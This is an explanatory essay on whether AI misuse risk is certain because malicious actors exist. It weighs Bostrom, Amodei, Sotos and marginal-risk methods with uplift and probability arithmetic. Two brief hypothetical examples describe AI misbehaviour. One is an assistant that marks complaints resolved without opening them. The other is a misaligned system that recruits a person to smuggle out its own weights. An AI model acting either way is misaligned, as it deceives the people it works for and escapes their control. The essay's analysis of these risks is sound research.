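# The argument that AI misuse risk is certain because malicious actors already exist

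## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually distinguish misuse from misalignment. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or takes actions, that its developers and users did not intend. Some people argue that misuse is the more certain danger because terrorists, criminals and hostile states already exist, while a dangerously misaligned AI may never appear. They conclude that effort spent on keeping AI from malicious actors cannot be wasted. Critics agree that malicious actors exist but say this proves little, because those actors may gain little from AI, or too little to cause a catastrophe.

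The dispute matters in practice because developers must divide limited safety effort between risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's thinking on four areas of risk but limits its technical strategy to misuse and misalignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separate teams for the two problems. Its Safeguards Analysis team works against misuse, and its Control and Alignment teams work against loss of control over AI systems. Some of the work overlaps. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the speaker proposed dropping the distinction altogether, partly because monitoring users takes much the same machinery as monitoring AI systems. But a researcher assigned to one problem is unavailable for the other, and anyone who believed that money spent on misuse could not be wasted would have a reason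 to give misuse more of the budget.

### The argument in steps

Nobody seems to have written the argument out whole. It turns up in pieces, in essays, textbooks and forum threads, and a fair reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Malicious actors exist: there are people, groups and states that intend serious harm to others.
2. They will use whatever helps them to do that harm.
3. Capable AI systems help them.
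4. Therefore misuse will happen.
5. Therefore safeguards against misuse cannot be wasted.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1, the certainty premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both build on it. *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, sets out the middle steps. It describes technology as "an amplifier of intentions" whose good and bad effects both reach further as it improves.

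*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to making the full argument. Its author expects very capable systems to arrive some time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expects people to use them for harm immediately. The evidence is a small episode involving image generators. The makers of DALL-E blocked pictures of famous people and pornography, but when the comparable Stable Diffusion was released to the public, users promptly made both. The author then describes worse cases, such as terrorists who use AI to pick out particular people or minorities. "People will try these things", the essay says, and the only open question is whether an AI system exists that can help them. The author therefore asserts steps 2 and 4 outright and treats step 3 as a matter of time.

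Even this essay does not go as far as step 5. Its author concludes that alignment, the work of preventing misalignment, gets too much investment relative to the prevention of deliberate harm, and that success against deliberate harm would also do much to solve alignment. One could accept this claim about priorities while admitting that much of the money might achieve nothing. The worry about misuse is familiar. A LessWrong list of common questions includes *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, and the answer given there is that measures against misuse are important but insufficient, because well-meaning people could also deploy a misaligned system.

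The reasoning from step 1 to step 4 is fairly sound if "misuse" in step 4 means misuse of any kind, however minor. Step 5 needs further support. Even if every earlier step is true, the effort put into a safeguard may be wasted because it fails to stop the misuse that occurs, or stops only misuse that would have done little damage. Step 3 is also incomplete, because "help" has to be measured against some alternative. Several of the terms below specify that comparison.

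### The terms

In misuse, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term, the user supplies the harmful objective, and the system need not depart from the user's intention. For example, a man might have a chatbot write letters in the voice of a bank to talk an elderly neighbour out of her savings, and the chatbot does exactly what he asks. It would be misalignment if an office manager told an AI assistant to clear a backlog of complaints and it marked every one resolved without opening it, which neither its maker nor the manager wanted.

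Shah and colleagues use narrower definitions. They count a harmful use as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes, and they count harm as misalignment only if the system causes it knowingly. Harm that the system causes without realising is a mistake. The broader sense of misuse suits the certainty argument better, because a hostile state that builds its own model for attacks is not going against a developer's wishes. Under either set of definitions, one event can involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious actor to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

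The baseline is what an actor could do without the AI system, using search engines, books, other software and other people. If a burglar who learned lock-picking from online videos can open two front doors in ten, that is his baseline. Uplift is how much using AI increases an actor's chance of success or the harm done. If using a chatbot to improve his technique lets the burglar open five doors in ten, the uplift is three doors in ten.

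Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift in much the same way, as the marginal increase beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend measuring it by experiment, on safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Some participants work with ordinary tools, web search included; others work with AI as well; and the AI system also attempts the task alone, so that researchers can tell whether the person contributed anything. Their preferred measure is a ratio,

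U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people alone),

which for the burglar comes to 2.5. The ratio is easy to read and allows comparison between very different tasks, but it conceals the starting point. An actor whose chance of success rises from one in a million to five in a million has a ratio of 5, and so has an actor who goes from 10% to 50%. Where the baseline is zero the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a flag for the closest scrutiny, and reasonably so, though it would appear even if the new chance of success were tiny. Anyone who wants to know how much extra harm to expect needs the difference between the two chances as well as the ratio.

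Propensity is how likely an actor who could carry out an attack is to attempt it. Almost no driver ever tries to steer into a crowd, for example, although nearly every driver could. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models attacks by lone individuals as a product of six factors, and treats propensity as separate from technical skill and the chance of evading the authorities. He estimates propensity at roughly three in ten million a year for the best-trained people in the model, before any effect of AI, but notes that experts disagree about the number and that public evidence for it is thin.

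The last term is misuse safeguard: a measure that stops users from getting dangerous help from a model. A chatbot that declines to draft a blackmail letter is an everyday example. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* has a similar definition, limited to technical measures that developers of the most advanced systems put in place. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a typical set:

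- training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests
- classifiers, which are separate programs that screen each request and each answer
- identity checks, account bans and, in the worst cases, reports to the police
- rewards for people who report jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse), and quick repairs once a jailbreak is known

Other protections work outside the model. For example, hardening a power grid against intrusion makes an attack less likely to succeed or less destructive, but the model remains as helpful to the attacker as before.

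### Four meanings of "certain"

A person who calls misuse risk certain may have any of four claims in mind, here in rising order of strength:

1. Attackers exist.
2. Attackers use AI.
3. AI-assisted harm of some kind occurs.
4. AI-assisted catastrophe occurs.

Each claim entails the ones above it but not the one below it. If somebody causes a catastrophe with AI, then AI-assisted harm has occurred, an attacker has used AI, and an attacker exists. But a violent group may have no interest in AI, a gang may use it and fail to cause harm, and a swindler may use it to steal only a few hundred pounds.

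Attackers clearly exist, and there is good evidence that they use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates the evidence as strong that criminal gangs and hackers working for states now rely on AI when they attack computer systems. The third claim depends on what "AI-assisted" means. If it means only that AI played some part, the claim is easy to satisfy, because it covers a fraudster who has a chatbot write an email he would otherwise have written himself. It is harder to show that AI has added harm. The same report leaves it uncertain whether AI has raised the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because cause and effect are difficult to establish. Similarly, it finds that malicious actors have tried to sway opinions and extract money with AI, but that there is little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or works better than manipulation by humans.

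The fourth claim is a forecast, and existing attackers can affect its probability but can't make it certain. Much of the disagreement comes from overlooking this. In the thread under *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a commenter granted that people would abuse AI systems short of superintelligence, but objected that the harm would have to be existential to take precedence over loss of control in the way the author wanted. One reply proposed a person who orders each new AI release to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. The commenter answered that such an order would become dangerous at nearly the same time as misalignment, so preventing it would buy little extra time. Both sides accepted the first three claims.

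### The value of a safeguard

Safeguards cost money and sometimes obstruct honest users, so whether one is worth having depends on quantities. A simple formula keeps them apart:

value of a safeguard = b × N × (a₁s₁ − a₀s₀) × H − cost

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of actors who have the intent.
- a is the chance that each of them makes an attempt, within a year for instance.
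- s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- The subscript 1 marks the situation with AI, and 0 the situation without it.
- H is the harm from one successful attack.
- b is the share of the increase that the safeguard removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).

The expected number of successful attacks in the year is N × a₀ × s₀ without AI, and N × a₁ × s₁ with AI and no safeguard. The difference is the number of successful attacks AI adds. Multiplying it by H gives the added harm, and b is the portion of that harm the safeguard prevents. Propensity affects both N and a, since N counts only people with the intent and a allows for those who have it but never act.

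In an example with invented figures, there are 1,000 would-be swindlers. Without AI, half of them attempt a fraud in a given year and one attempt in ten succeeds, which gives 50 frauds. With AI, 80% try and one attempt in five succeeds, which gives 160. At £5,000 a fraud, the 110 extra frauds cost the victims £550,000. A safeguard that removes half of the increase saves £275,000, and if it costs £100,000 to run, its net value is £175,000.

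*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula. It breaks misuse risk into the number of actors, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage, and it estimates the risk without AI first to find how much AI adds. Clymer and colleagues also subtract the risk without an AI assistant from the risk with a safeguarded one, but they hold the number of attempts fixed, so AI changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Letting a vary makes sense because an easier attack may tempt people who would not otherwise have bothered. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method of Murray and colleagues to cyberattacks, all four factors contribute to the estimated increase and none dominates. Holding H constant is also a simplification, since H needs separate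 values with and without AI if AI makes each successful attack worse.

Somebody who accepts the certainty premise accepts only that N is above zero, not any particular value of a, s, H or b. If AI changes neither the number of attempts nor their success, the bracket is zero and the safeguard is worth minus its cost, however large N is. In the swindlers' case that would be a loss of £100,000. The value is also minus the cost if b is zero, as it could be when attackers can get equal help from an open-weight model. Anybody can download and run such a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that malicious actors can bypass its safeguards.

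People usually show that malicious actors exist by pointing to the harm they have already done, nearly all of it without AI. That record is evidence for N, but it is equally evidence for a₀s₀, which the formula subtracts. Misalignment has no such term to subtract. Murray and colleagues remark that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in this sense, because without the AI system there is nothing to lose control of.

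## The case that misuse is certain

Writers who argue most carefully that someone will cause mass destruction usually combine the existence of malice with a claim about technology, that people who could once do only limited damage will soon be able to do a great deal. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made this argument about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired magazine. He wrote that using these technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials, and that their ability to copy themselves would multiply the damage. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would give extremists, who already existed, far more destructive means, in "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

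### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

Bostrom developed the idea further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn holds at least one, so continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

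Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, an atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have found the same method. A government could have closed the physics departments, but somebody would have guessed the reason or leaked it. No one could have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. In Bostrom's telling, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious go on to destroy many cities. That is his optimistic version, in which governments keep some control through constant surveillance and executions on the spot.

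Bostrom's argument that an easy method of destruction would lead to ruined cities depends on what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating an action is, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". Some would act out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion. Any given person is very unlikely to be one of them, but a large enough population almost certainly includes some. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

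This is probably the most persuasive form of the certainty premise, since it does not depend on the survival of any particular terrorist group. But Bostrom thinks the residual is dangerous only when it overlaps with the people a technology empowers, and when few people are empowered there may be no overlap. He remarks that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of actors having that ability would not be very alarming.

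The more damage each attack does, the smaller the overlap needs to be. Bostrom imagines a task that takes five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is a single bulky nuclear device of low yield, most cities would probably escape and civilization might well survive. If the result is a biological agent that could kill billions, he expects civilization to fall within a few years, because one successful group would be enough.

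For the same reason, he doubts that reducing malice would help much. He suggests that halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from one to more than a thousand. Halving the number of willing attackers averts disaster only if it brings the number from above that threshold to below it. On a scale of powers of ten, a halving covers about 0.3 of a step. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of three to six steps, halving makes a difference in 5% to 10% of cases. Someone who accepts this estimate has a reason to concentrate on denying people the means to attack.

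Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it contains none.

### Amodei on motive and ability

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei applies the argument to AI. He asks the reader to suppose that anyone can rent an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner and does whatever it is told. He then quotes Joy, and takes from him the idea that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. In the quoted passage, Joy writes that nuclear weapons long required protected information and materials that were effectively unavailable. Hardly any of the people who wanted to destroy a city could do it. Amodei writes that a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting, but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague.

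Amodei next argues that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill large numbers of strangers at great risk to themselves. Amodei names some exceptions: Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He thinks these cases became huge stories because they were so unusual. He adds that none of the attackers used a contagious agent, because even they couldn't make or obtain one.

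AI would break the correlation between ability and restraint. A capable enough system could guide a person of average knowledge through a long, error-prone process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone with a faulty computer. The disturbed loner would then have the ability of a PhD virologist without the virologist's reasons for restraint. Amodei worries that many such people may exist and that, given an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

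Amodei says he would bet against biological attacks following the moment they become widely possible, but he expects a serious risk of a major attack across millions of people over a few years. He concedes that people able to attack may not try, which he considers the best objection to his view, and he warns near the start of the essay that he does not intend anything in it to convey certainty or even likelihood. "Sooner or later" is therefore best read as part of a conditional claim that if a large number of malicious people had an easy method, one of them would eventually use it. He offers separate evidence, about uplift, on whether AI will give them such a method.

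Recent warnings from research bodies are conditional too. Anadolu Agency reports that the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk expects AI to become powerful enough to significantly strengthen criminals, terrorist groups and hostile states unless governments and companies improve their safety measures. The Cambridge researchers assume that these attackers exist and argue that AI would make them more powerful.

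### One attacker, and an earlier danger

The idea that a single attacker is enough predates Amodei's essay. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) start from the premise that "There will always be those with the worst of intentions". They argue that when many actors have access to a dangerous technology, just one can cause significant devastation, even without malice. A research team might publish an AI system for biology, sincerely believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. If somebody then used the system to develop a weapon, more cautious teams could not undo the decision to publish, however many there were.

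Hendrycks and colleagues also cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They expected AI assistants to increase that number by orders of magnitude, and the risk with it. They acknowledged that the AI systems of 2023 were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every danger they described. So they were forecasting that AI would make malicious actors more capable, and they took the existence of those actors as given.

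In the comments under *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, its author argues that deliberate harm should be expected first, because misalignment matters mainly once people can no longer check an AI system's solutions thoroughly, whereas a much weaker system can already help someone who means harm. The Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, gave a figure of 15% for the chance that loss of control over AGI would end humanity or drastically curtail its future, if AGI arrived by 2070. The author objects that this estimate tacitly depends on humanity having survived the deliberate misuse of earlier systems.

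The logic is sound, but the size of the correction depends on how dangerous the earlier misuse is. The author puts the corrected figure well below 5%. For misuse alone to reduce 15% to 5%, it would need a two-thirds chance of preventing humanity from ever reaching the later danger, and the essay gives no evidence for a probability that high. The author's estimate rests partly on other reasons, such as the hope that solving misuse would also make misalignment less likely.

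John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, writes in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) that a superintelligence "may never appear", while malevolent people equipped with capable software exist now. He reasons that an intelligence can do harm only through things it can act on, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology, and that people already control those. Making them harder to abuse would therefore protect against human attackers today and against a hostile superintelligence later, if one came. This is a good reason to think some defensive work would help whichever danger turned out to be real. The argument applies more readily to controls on weapons and laboratories than to a chatbot's refusals, because a hostile superintelligence would not need to get past those refusals.

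Sotos adds that the total risk cannot exceed 100%. If human attackers already had a 99% chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a murderous superintelligence could raise the total by at most one percentage point. This limit matters only if the human risk is that high, which he argues using a calculation about large numbers of people.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Let N be the number of people able to carry out an attack. (In the formula for the value of a safeguard, N stood for the number of actors with the intent.) Let p be the chance that any one of these people attempts an attack in a given year. Each person holds back with probability 1 − p, and if they all decide independently, the chance that every one of them holds back is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt in the year is therefore

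1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose p is one in ten million. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, reports that an earlier modeller, Cooper, used this figure for the release of a deadly biological agent, and it is of the same order as Righetti's estimate of propensity among the best-trained people. The results are as follows:

| People able to attack | Expected attempts per year | Chance of an attempt within a year | Chance of an attempt within ten years |
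|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | over 99.99% |

The people in the two rows are equally malicious on average. An attempt is a remote possibility in one row and likely in the other because ten thousand times as many people are able to make it. The claim that AI will cause this increase is a claim about uplift, and someone who rejects it can accept everything Bostrom says about the residual and still expect no attempt for a very long time.

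A defender could reply that malice at least guarantees that p is above zero, so the chance of an attempt approaches 100% as the years pass. This is true if p and N stay constant, but the chance would take about 6,900 years to reach 50% with 1,000 able people, compared with roughly eight months with 10 million. Saying that misuse is certain eventually is therefore a weak claim without a date, and few people give one. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, did so in a $400 bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker. UnHerd reports that Rees bet that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The deadline had passed and the bet was still unsettled when the article appeared. The wording also covers accidents, so Rees could win without a malicious actor being involved.

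The arithmetic does not require malice. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) gives the example of a future Earth of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a button that would cause total destruction. If each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, civilization has a 99% chance of collapsing within the decade. The example takes it as given that 500 people have this power, and once they do, very little ill will or clumsiness is enough to make collapse almost certain.

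Sotos says his results depend mainly on how many people are able to end civilization. He assumes that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, which he thinks is probably too low. Civilization's median remaining lifetime is then 231 years with 3,000 such people and 23 years with 30,000. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than any one of the 3,000 would shorten the 231 years by only 28 days. He concludes that the most dangerous software would be software that greatly increased the number of people able to end civilization, even if it fell far short of superintelligence.

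His most alarming figure comes from counting about 180,000 researchers who had each published at least five papers involving genetic techniques, and assuming that all of them were able to cause a collapse. That gives a median time to collapse of 3.8 years, or about a one-in-six chance every year. The world's survival in the five years since he wrote is only weak evidence against his inputs, because it had roughly a 40% chance of lasting that long even if they were right. The better objection is to the count. Sotos admits that this part of his essay is speculative, and in the earlier paper he grants that the number of people actually engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller.

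If Amodei is right about the correlation, the growth is steeper, because AI may add people who are more dangerous on average than those who already have the ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 experts with a p of one in ten million, and AI then gives the same ability to a million non-experts with a p of one in a million. The yearly chance of an attempt rises from 0.01% to 63%, because the number of able people has grown about a thousandfold and their average willingness about tenfold. Malice does affect the result here, but only because AI has given the ability to a more malicious group.

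### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that people act independently, but attackers imitate one another and may respond to the same events. Bostrom expects that after a first attack with an easy weapon, the idea would be prominent everywhere. If attempts cluster, the chance of any attempt in a given year is lower than the formula gives for the same average number of attempts. For example, suppose that 10 million people are able to attack, and that p is zero in nine years out of ten and one in a million in the other, when about ten attempts would be expected. The average is still one attempt a year, but the chance of any attempt in a randomly chosen year is 10% instead of 63%.

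Uncertainty about p has a similar effect and bears more directly on the claim that misuse is certain. If p is equally likely to be two in ten million or zero, perhaps because nobody with the motive for this kind of attack has the patience for a long project, the average is again one in ten million. But with 10 million able people, the chance of an attempt within a year is 43%, and more years or more able people can never raise it above 50%. The chance of an attempt cannot exceed the chance that somebody would make one if able, and the existence of attackers with other aims does not settle whether anybody would.

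Differences between people, however, raise the chance of an attempt, so long as people still act independently. Sotos points out that, for a given average p, the chance is lowest when everyone has the same p. If one person among 10 million is able and determined to attack, an attempt is certain, whereas the same average spread evenly over all 10 million gives a 63% chance. Sotos mentions somebody who acquires the skills in order to end civilization, and a believer in certain misuse might well have such a person in mind. But that person has to succeed in acquiring the skills, and if motive and ability have tended to exclude each other, as Amodei suggests, few such people will have done so without AI.

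The formula also counts attempts that fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − ps)^N. With 10 million able people and p at one in ten million, a success rate of 10% gives a yearly chance of 9.5%, and a success rate of 1% gives about 1%. The danger remains, since AI could raise s as well as N, but estimating it also requires an estimate of s.

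Sotos assumes in his model that the technology never fails once someone triggers it, and he counts only people who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on the scale required. That is a legitimate choice, but it makes the number of such people, N, much harder to establish. For nuclear weapons he puts N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although many more people understand how the weapons work. By the same standard, the number of published biologists is a poor guide to how many people could end civilization.

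Finally, one person's attempt may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. That depends on whether a simple, easily executed and immensely destructive method exists. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls such methods "recipes for ruin" and regards their existence as a crux in many debates about existential risk. As an alternative to Bostrom's view, he proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now.

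Intuition is a poor guide to which hypothesis is true. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, declared that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also argues that the answer depends on society as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a germ could cause a pandemic, for instance, depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already respond to it, so a recipe that would ruin one society might fail in another that had prepared for it.

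## The case that the existence of attackers proves little

A critic can accept Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, Amodei's account of motive and ability, and the arithmetic of many actors, and still deny that the existence of attackers makes AI misuse a certain danger. We can know that malicious people exist without knowing how much AI adds to what they can do.

### One known factor among several

Without malicious actors the risk of misuse would be zero, but their existence doesn't show how large the risk is. Oxygen has a similar role in house fires. No house burns without it, but an insurer can't predict which houses will burn from the fact that they all contain it, because a fire also needs fuel and a spark. Even if everyone agrees that malicious actors exist, someone still has to estimate how many there are, along with the other quantities in the formula for a safeguard's value.

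Risk is usually defined as a combination of the likelihood of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. *CENTRY* (2026) uses this definition, which it takes from the US standards agency NIST. Here the event is a harmful outcome, and the existence of someone who wants to cause it is only one of the conditions for it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, point out that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the attackers' skills and resources as well as their intentions and the AI model. They ask whether a system can serve a given harmful purpose, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice. Knowing only that attackers exist is not enough to answer any of these questions.

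AI developers already set their own limits by uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone do harm. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, developers' safety policies focus mostly on whether a model gives non-experts enough help to produce and use a weapon reliably. The improvement in their ability must be statistically significant and large enough to matter. Evidence that people want such weapons does not show that a model meets this test.

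Knowledge about attackers can bear on the other factors. A group with money, patience and trained staff, for example, is more likely to succeed than a lone amateur. But knowing what attackers are like goes well beyond knowing for certain that they exist.

### Malice before AI

People who wanted to kill strangers in large numbers existed long before chatbots, so the premise that malicious actors exist was as true in 1995 as it is now. Whatever risk they posed then is part of the baseline. If the risk is higher now, something else must have changed, such as what these people can do or how willing they are to try.

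People argued in much this way in 1995. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes how Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill against bomb-making information on the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information, but the version that became law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the foundation of online banking and shopping. Bombers and criminals existed in both cases, but their existence didn't show how much more dangerous the new technology made them.

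Sometimes a technology does make malicious actors much more dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Teenagers were presumably no more malicious than their parents had been, but the internet gave them new means to do harm.

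The argument from constancy has two limits. First, AI could increase the number of malicious actors, for example if a chatbot encouraged a resentful user's fantasies of revenge, and it could make existing ones more willing to act by making an attack easier. Second, the number of attackers matters even if it never changes, because it multiplies the effect of any help AI gives them. A defender of the premise could therefore strengthen the case considerably by counting attackers, although that is harder than showing that some exist.

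### From some misuse to catastrophic misuse

Some misuse of AI is certain, but that doesn't make catastrophic misuse certain. The two are easy to confuse because "misuse" covers both a faked photograph and an engineered plague. The evidence for certainty comes from the easy and frequent kinds of misuse, not from the rare and terrible kinds that give reason to worry. The celebrity pictures from Stable Diffusion, for example, are good evidence that people will try something easy and forbidden, but no evidence that AI will make mass murder easy.

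*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out the steps between a harmful use of AI and a catastrophe for civilization. The use must have serious effects in the world, the effects must spread widely, and attempts to stop them must fail before catastrophe results. Extinction would require that recovery fail as well. Evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. If each of the four transitions from harmful use to civilizational catastrophe had a one-in-five chance, given the ones before, a harmful use that was certain to occur would have a 1 in 625 chance of ending in catastrophe.

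The gap between minor and major harm is wider for some kinds of misuse than for others. Writing better scam letters does not bring a fraudster closer to creating a deadly pathogen. But an intruder who learns to break into a shop's computers may be able to break into a hospital's by similar methods, so frequent small cyberattacks are somewhat better evidence of large ones. Anyone who cites minor misuse as evidence of major harm therefore has to specify the kind of misuse.

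### The marginal-risk approach

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for doing this. Narayanan was among the 25 authors, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to an earlier policy brief. They were concerned with open-weight models, or open models for short, and defined marginal risk as the additional risk to society compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. The method has six steps:

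1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present the evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The existence of malicious actors belongs to step 1, and an analyst who stopped there would have five steps left.

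Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to sexual images of real people that are altered or generated without their consent. The attackers are individuals and online groups who target public figures or people they know. The risk was already serious because people had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used earlier machine-learning techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. To defend against this, social media companies could remove the images, and a non-profit coordinated removals across platforms.

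Open image models added a good deal to this. Users could adapt a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared the adapted version, people without technical skill could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Several incidents had already caused clear harm. New defences looked difficult because the models could run on a phone and nobody could recall them, though a crackdown on specially adapted models and on distribution was feasible. The main uncertainty concerned small, anonymous or encrypted services, where abusers could escape moderation. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable because of what the new tools let malicious people do, since such people had been around since the days of Photoshop.

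Their other worked example was software that searches automatically for security flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models low in this case because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with such models, comparable tools had existed for years, and defenders could use the same tools. They made this judgement in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved.

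In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risk. They still oppose sweeping restrictions on models, partly because defenders have already coped with tools that find flaws far better than unaided humans can. They point out that a biological attacker needs things besides information, such as materials, equipment and practical know-how, and they would focus defences on those needs. So a finding of low marginal risk applies to a particular threat and date, and a critic can't assume it holds for every later model.

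Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade seven published studies of misuse, and found the analysis in six of them incomplete. They added that these studies were insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, though not wrong for that reason. The gap remained in 2026, when Vaccaro and colleagues complained that reports by red teams, the testers who try to get harmful output from a model, rarely include a measure of what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search.

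### Added to what?

How much risk AI adds depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two, a world without modern AI and one that already contains the most dangerous models available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that judging a model by the risk it adds is sensible in general. But it describes companies whose policies let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

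Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous one. Every developer can truthfully say its own release adds little, but after ten releases the chance has risen about sixfold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the boiling frog, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially.

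The LessWrong essay *Marginal risk is BS* goes further and treats the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a badly secured laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Other laboratories' carelessness would be a poor reason to tolerate that. The complaint is fair when a company justifies a large total risk by pointing to how little it adds. If three developers each had an independent 90% chance of causing a disaster, the third would add less than one percentage point to the risk from the other two, but it would still be unsafe.

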